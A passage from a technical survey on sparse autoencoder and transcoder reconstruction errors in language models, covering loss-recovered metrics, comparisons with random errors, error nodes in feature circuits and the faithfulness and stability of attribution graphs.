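where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, describes how strongly the predictions respond to a small change in each direction. Suppose the response is 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another, perpendicular one. An error of length 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.5 along the first and 0.00125 along the second. The squared error is 0.25 in both cases.

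The approximation fails for larger errors, partly because real activations sit on plateaus, regions where moving the activation barely changes the output. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations of GPT-2 small towards random ones without changing their length. The predictions barely changed until a real activation had been rotated by about 40 degrees, but they changed immediately when the starting point was an artificial activation with a realistic mean and covariance. An error can thus be nearly harmless up to a certain length and harmful beyond it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from SAE latents also lacked plateaus, even when their statistics resembled those of real activations. Reconstructions are also sums of latents, so they may be more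 sensitive to perturbations than the activations they replace, although that experiment did not test reconstructions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared error vectors from several SAEs after scaling them to the same lengths. Errors from end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, had little effect on that output up to a length of about 50, after which the effect grew rapidly. The effect of errors from ordinary SAEs did not stay small over such a long range. Among ordinary SAEs, errors from those with a lower L0 damaged the output more at the same length.

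Squared error is also a poor guide to which individual predictions will change. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test of GPT-2 small on 1,000 questions from Lambada, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The model answered 26.6 per cent correctly. Squared errors had roughly the same distribution whether the SAE turned a right answer into a wrong one or left it right.

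### Splice cost and loss recovered

Many papers convert the splice cost (the rise in prediction loss, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}$) into a percentage called loss recovered, using a third loss, $L_{\mathrm{ablated}}$, from a run in which the researcher destroys the activations:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}{L_{\mathrm{ablated}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}} .$$

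The usual baseline is zero ablation, which sets every activation at the layer to zero. If the loss is 2 nats originally, 3 with the SAE and 13 under zero ablation, the SAE recovers $1 - 1/11$, or 91 per cent. Yet a rise from 2 to 3 nats is severe, like going from a choice among about 7 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 20.

The score is high because the baseline is a model with no usable activations, which performs worse than almost any alternative. If replacing each activation with the average one gave a loss of 7, the same SAE would recover only 80 per cent against that baseline. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* describes zero ablation as a generous baseline and puts good SAEs at 80 to 99 per cent. With the losses in the example, that range corresponds to increases in loss of 2.2 down to 0.11 nats from splicing in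 the SAE.

A more informative measure is the amount of training compute that would produce a model with the same loss. When Gao and colleagues spliced an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Few researchers can use this measure, because it requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for the model being studied.

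Splice cost depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose the original model gives that token a probability of 0.5 and two other tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and splicing in the SAE swaps the probabilities of the other two. The splice cost on this token is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.42. KL divergence is the stricter test, though some of the differences it detects may be noise that an SAE doesn't need to reproduce.

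The effect of reconstruction errors also depends on the text. The GPT-2 SAEs in the Lambada test had trained on 128-token passages. On longer passages, their squared error, L0 and the loss added by splicing in their reconstructions all rose steeply, most of all in the early layers. A single figure for added loss can also hide differences between tasks. On Lambada, reconstructions at layers 10 and 11 raised the loss by about the same amount, but those at layer 11 reduced accuracy more.

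Measuring output degradation one layer at a time does not show what would happen if SAEs replaced several layers at once. In the same experiments, splicing in one SAE usually increased the squared error of SAEs at later layers, which then reconstructed activations that the first SAE had already distorted. The error at layer 9 increased regardless of which earlier layer's SAE was spliced in.

### SAE errors and random errors of the same length

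In March 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors degraded the output of GPT-2 small more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations with their SAE reconstructions, on 2 million tokens, and compared the effect with that of random points at the same distance from the original activations. At every layer, the reconstructions raised KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did.

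Shrinkage did not cause the gap. Similar errors accumulating over many tokens did not cause it either, because the divergence was still more than twice as large when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. The gap varied widely from token to token, with many reconstructions doing about as much damage as a typical random error and many others doing far more. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that lowering the squared error further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model.

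The result depended on the choice of random error. Gurnee's random errors were isotropic, meaning every direction was equally likely. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel found that isotropic errors affect GPT-2 much less than errors that match the mean and covariance of real activations.

The formula for small errors shows why. For random errors of length $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, the average divergence is

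$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\operatorname{tr} F}{d} \quad \text{(isotropic)}, \qquad \text{or about} \quad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma} \quad \text{(with covariance } \Sigma\text{)}.$$

Suppose a model's output depends equally on 100 directions in its 768-dimensional activation space and not at all on the rest. An isotropic error has 13 per cent of its squared length in those 100 directions. If half the activations' variance lies there, an error with the same covariance as the activations has 50 per cent, and its effect is 3.8 times as large. An SAE error could therefore reach a ratio like Gurnee's just by varying in the same directions as the activations.

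Engels and colleagues cite Heimersheim and Mendel's work as one of two studies in which Gurnee's effect disappears, but Heimersheim and Mendel did not test SAE errors. Lee and Heimersheim ran that test and also found a flaw in the earlier baseline, which moved the original activation towards another one. This adds some of the new activation but also subtracts some of the original, and the subtraction alone does a lot of damage. Their improved baselines, which they call mixtures, use the difference between two activations unrelated to the original.

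| Direction of the random error | What a comparison with SAE errors tests |
|---|---|
| Isotropic | Whether SAE errors affect the output more than errors in an average direction |
| From the original towards another activation | Little, because part of the effect comes from removing the original |
| Difference between two artificial activations with realistic covariance | Whether SAE errors do more damage than their overall distribution of directions would explain |
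| Difference between two unrelated real activations | Whether SAE errors do more damage than an arbitrary combination of features |

Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap with isotropic errors. With either mixture, the average divergence was generally close to that of the SAE reconstructions, and at layer 6 it nearly matched for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Agreement varied considerably between layers, so it would be too strong to say that the gap disappears overall. The two mixtures had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its finding that the model is especially sensitive to perturbations towards real activations.

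The new baselines change the explanation for the damage, but SAE errors still do several times as much damage as featureless noise of the same length. An error vector made up largely of missing features would be a combination of features, so we should expect it to do about as much damage as the difference between two real activations. Errors that match that baseline could therefore still reflect a serious loss of information. Random errors with matched covariance are also a poor comparison when one direction holds most of the variance, because nearly all of them then point along that direction.

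### Error nodes in feature circuits

Researchers who trace circuits, the parts of a model that together perform a task, need to know where in the model reconstruction errors damage its output. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Sam Marks and colleagues write each activation as a sum of SAE latents and an error vector. Each latent becomes a node in a graph of the model's computation, and the whole error vector becomes a single error node. Including the error node keeps the graph equivalent to the original model, but researchers can't interpret it as they would a latent.

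One of their tasks is subject–verb agreement across a relative clause. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model should prefer a plural verb such as "go". The score $m$ is the difference between the model's raw outputs (logits) for the right and wrong verb forms. To measure a node's effect, a researcher replaces the node's value with its value from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number and records the change in $m$. Running the model once per node would take too long, so the method estimates these changes from gradients and keeps the nodes with the largest estimates.

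A circuit $C$ then receives a faithfulness score,

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $M$ is the full model and $m(C)$ is the score when every node outside the circuit has its average value. For the empty circuit $\varnothing$, every node has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. Averaging out the error nodes in the residual stream lowered this score much more than averaging out those for attention and feed-forward outputs. One likely reason is that the residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer, not just one.

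In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, Taras Kutsyk, Tim Hua and colleagues investigated these error nodes in Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, as part of the AI Safety Camp research programme. They first found a problem with the faithfulness score. On many sentences, the full model hardly preferred either verb form, so the denominator was close to zero and the ratio could take almost any value. For example, if $m(\varnothing)$ is 0.2, $m(M)$ is 0.3 and $m(C)$ is 0.8, faithfulness is 6.

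The full model scored above 4 on 16,433 of the 50,538 sentences. On those sentences alone, the average faithfulness of a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The lower average describes few individual sentences well, because the circuit worked on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examines three well-known circuits that don't use SAEs and finds that their scores also depend heavily on details of the experiment.

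When Kutsyk and colleagues averaged out the residual-stream error nodes at the last token in all but the final two layers, faithfulness on the filtered sentences fell to 0.13. They then restored the 25 most important latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, keeping the error nodes averaged out, and faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the error nodes' influence therefore seems to pass through latents that later SAEs capture. The largest losses came from error nodes in layers 11 to 18. Averaging out all of these lowered faithfulness to about 0.3, while averaging out those in smaller groups of early layers had little effect.

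Kutsyk and colleagues favor the explanation that the model builds up some features over several layers and the SAEs miss the intermediate steps. The error nodes could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs never learned. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Other parts of a model also sometimes compensate for an ablation, which makes the ablated part look less important than it was.

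Another possible explanation is that the later layers malfunction because a reconstruction without its error vector is unlike anything they normally receive. Restoring the error would then help by returning the activation to its normal range, even if the error contained no information about the sentence. A commenter on the study raised this objection and suggested that it applies most naturally to the nonlinear part of the error.

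The patching results count against a return to the normal activation range as the full explanation. When Kutsyk and colleagues inserted error vectors from a sentence with the other grammatical number, the model shifted towards the other verb form. A general return to the normal range would not favour either form, so the error vectors must contain some information about number. The commenter agreed that this weakened the objection, but both effects could be present. Another variant set the error nodes to zero instead of averaging them. This should have moved the activations further from their normal range, yet restoring latents worked better, and faithfulness returned to 1 with 100 restored latents in layers 16 to 19.

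### How attribution graphs count the error

Anthropic's attribution graphs measure the share of a computation that passes through error nodes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Each layer and token has an error node, which represents the error vector, the part of the block's true output that the transcoder fails to predict. Error nodes affect later nodes but have no inputs of their own.

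To score a graph, a researcher takes the absolute strength of every connection and scales the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$. The total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

Every path to the output starts at either an input token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens. The completeness score is more lenient: it averages, across nodes, the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, weighting each node by its influence on the output.

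Suppose the output depends on a chain of two latents, so there are three steps from the input token to the output, and errors supply 10 per cent of the input at each step. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is $0.9^3$, or 0.73. The difference grows with the length of the chain.

On one representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for transcoders with 10 million latents:

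| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate one for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Errors therefore account for 39 per cent of the influence on the output in the first graph and 63 per cent in the second, although the completeness scores are nearly equal. Path length probably explains most of the difference. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding average path length gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores.

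An average over prompts can hide cases where errors dominate. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a malware request with scrambled spelling and mixed capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the cause of the refusal.

A high score does not prove that the graph describes the model's own mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the model and in its transcoder version, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew in later layers. Without error nodes to correct it, the transcoder version of an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

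Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, provide a direct comparison of variance-based and output-based scores. They trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, with different rules for choosing the active latents, and scored graphs for the same 100 prompts:

| Activation rule | L0 (all layers) | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
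| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The transcoder with the lowest FVU also has the best graph scores, but JumpReLU has the highest FVU and the second-best scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's scores to its larger number of active latents, which gives influence more routes that avoid error nodes. The three lowest replacement scores differ only slightly for a sample of 100 prompts.

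Scores from different projects are harder to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 70 to 80 per cent of the variance explained. Zhuo and colleagues explained a similar share of the variance but had a considerably lower replacement score, and they used different models, prompts and L0 values.

The replacement score also does not account for sparsity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs directly from the neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks. With every neuron included, there is no reconstruction error and the score is exactly 1, though the graph is no simpler than the model. When only 10 to 100 units were active, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

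### How stable the graphs are

Attribution graphs can have millions of connections, so researchers prune them before interpreting them. Pruning leaves more of the computation unexplained. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

The choice of pruning threshold also affects which circuit a researcher finds. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned each graph in nine ways by combining strict and lenient thresholds for nodes and connections. On both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, two of the resulting circuits shared, on average, about a third of their combined connections. Some disagreement was inevitable because Parekh chose settings that would prune different parts of the graph. But even with three settings that ran from strict to lenient, only 2.5 per cent of connections survived all three.

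The few stable connections made up 78 per cent of the total strength of direct connections in the three-setting analysis. Parekh also copied the values of the stable nodes from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer 57 per cent as far as copying all the nodes did, compared with 20 per cent for random sets of nodes of the same size.

Graphs can be more stable across layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the latents behind a linear probe's score and compares the graphs for probes at adjacent layers. Their overlap was about 0.9 from the early middle layers onwards. This overlap measures agreement between layers on the same prompt, so it doesn't conflict with Parekh's result on thresholds.

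Interventions can also cause instability by changing which latents are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied graphs between TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Standard graphs assume that the same latents stay active after an intervention, but setting a single latent to zero broke this assumption in 74 to 89 per cent of cases on five public pairs of SAEs. Li's alternative predicts every latent's new reading and then reapplies the TopK rule. On one pair, this lowered the median error in the predicted latent values from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

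Li's method predicted latent values more accurately than the standard graph, but those values gave worse predictions of the model's output. On a subject–verb agreement task, Li wrote the predicted values back into the model and left the error vector as it was before the intervention. The average error in the predicted change in output was 0.285 with Li's method, 0.146 with the standard graph and 0.237 when predicting no change. When one latent switches on and another switches off, the reconstruction changes by more than the activation does. In the real model, the error vector also changes and cancels the excess, which an error node with no inputs cannot reproduce.

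### A budget in units of output

An output-based budget measures each repair by the fall in splice cost or KL divergence instead of squared error, and its entries can differ sharply from those in a variance-based budget. Suppose the error vector consists of two perpendicular parts of equal length, so each accounts for half of the squared error. The splice cost is 0.20 nats with both parts present, 0.18 with only the first and 0.01 with only the second. Averaging over both orders of repair assigns 0.185 nats to the first part and 0.015 to the second. Repairing only the first part would lower the splice cost from 0.20 to 0.01 nats, but a variance-based budget would give the two parts equal weight.

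Plateaus can make the order of repairs matter more. If each part alone added 0.01 nats to the loss but the two together added 0.20, the first repair would remove 0.19 and the second only 0.01, whichever part was repaired first. Averaging over the two orders would assign 0.10 to each part and obscure the fact that neither part does much harm alone.

Researchers have divided a real SAE's error this way only once, and the two kinds of budget roughly agreed. The linear and nonlinear errors that Engels and colleagues separated each restored about as much of the lost prediction performance as their size suggested. The budgets might disagree under a finer division. The subject–verb experiments show that error vectors in a few layers can be decisive for one task, and a feature that matters only for that task could account for a negligible share of the total variance.

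A researcher could also compare how much each part of the error degrades the model's output with the effect of a random, covariance-matched error of the same length. A part that does much more damage than its random counterpart deserves attention even if it is short. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the model may have other ways to compute the same result, or the text may not have required the information that the SAE lost.
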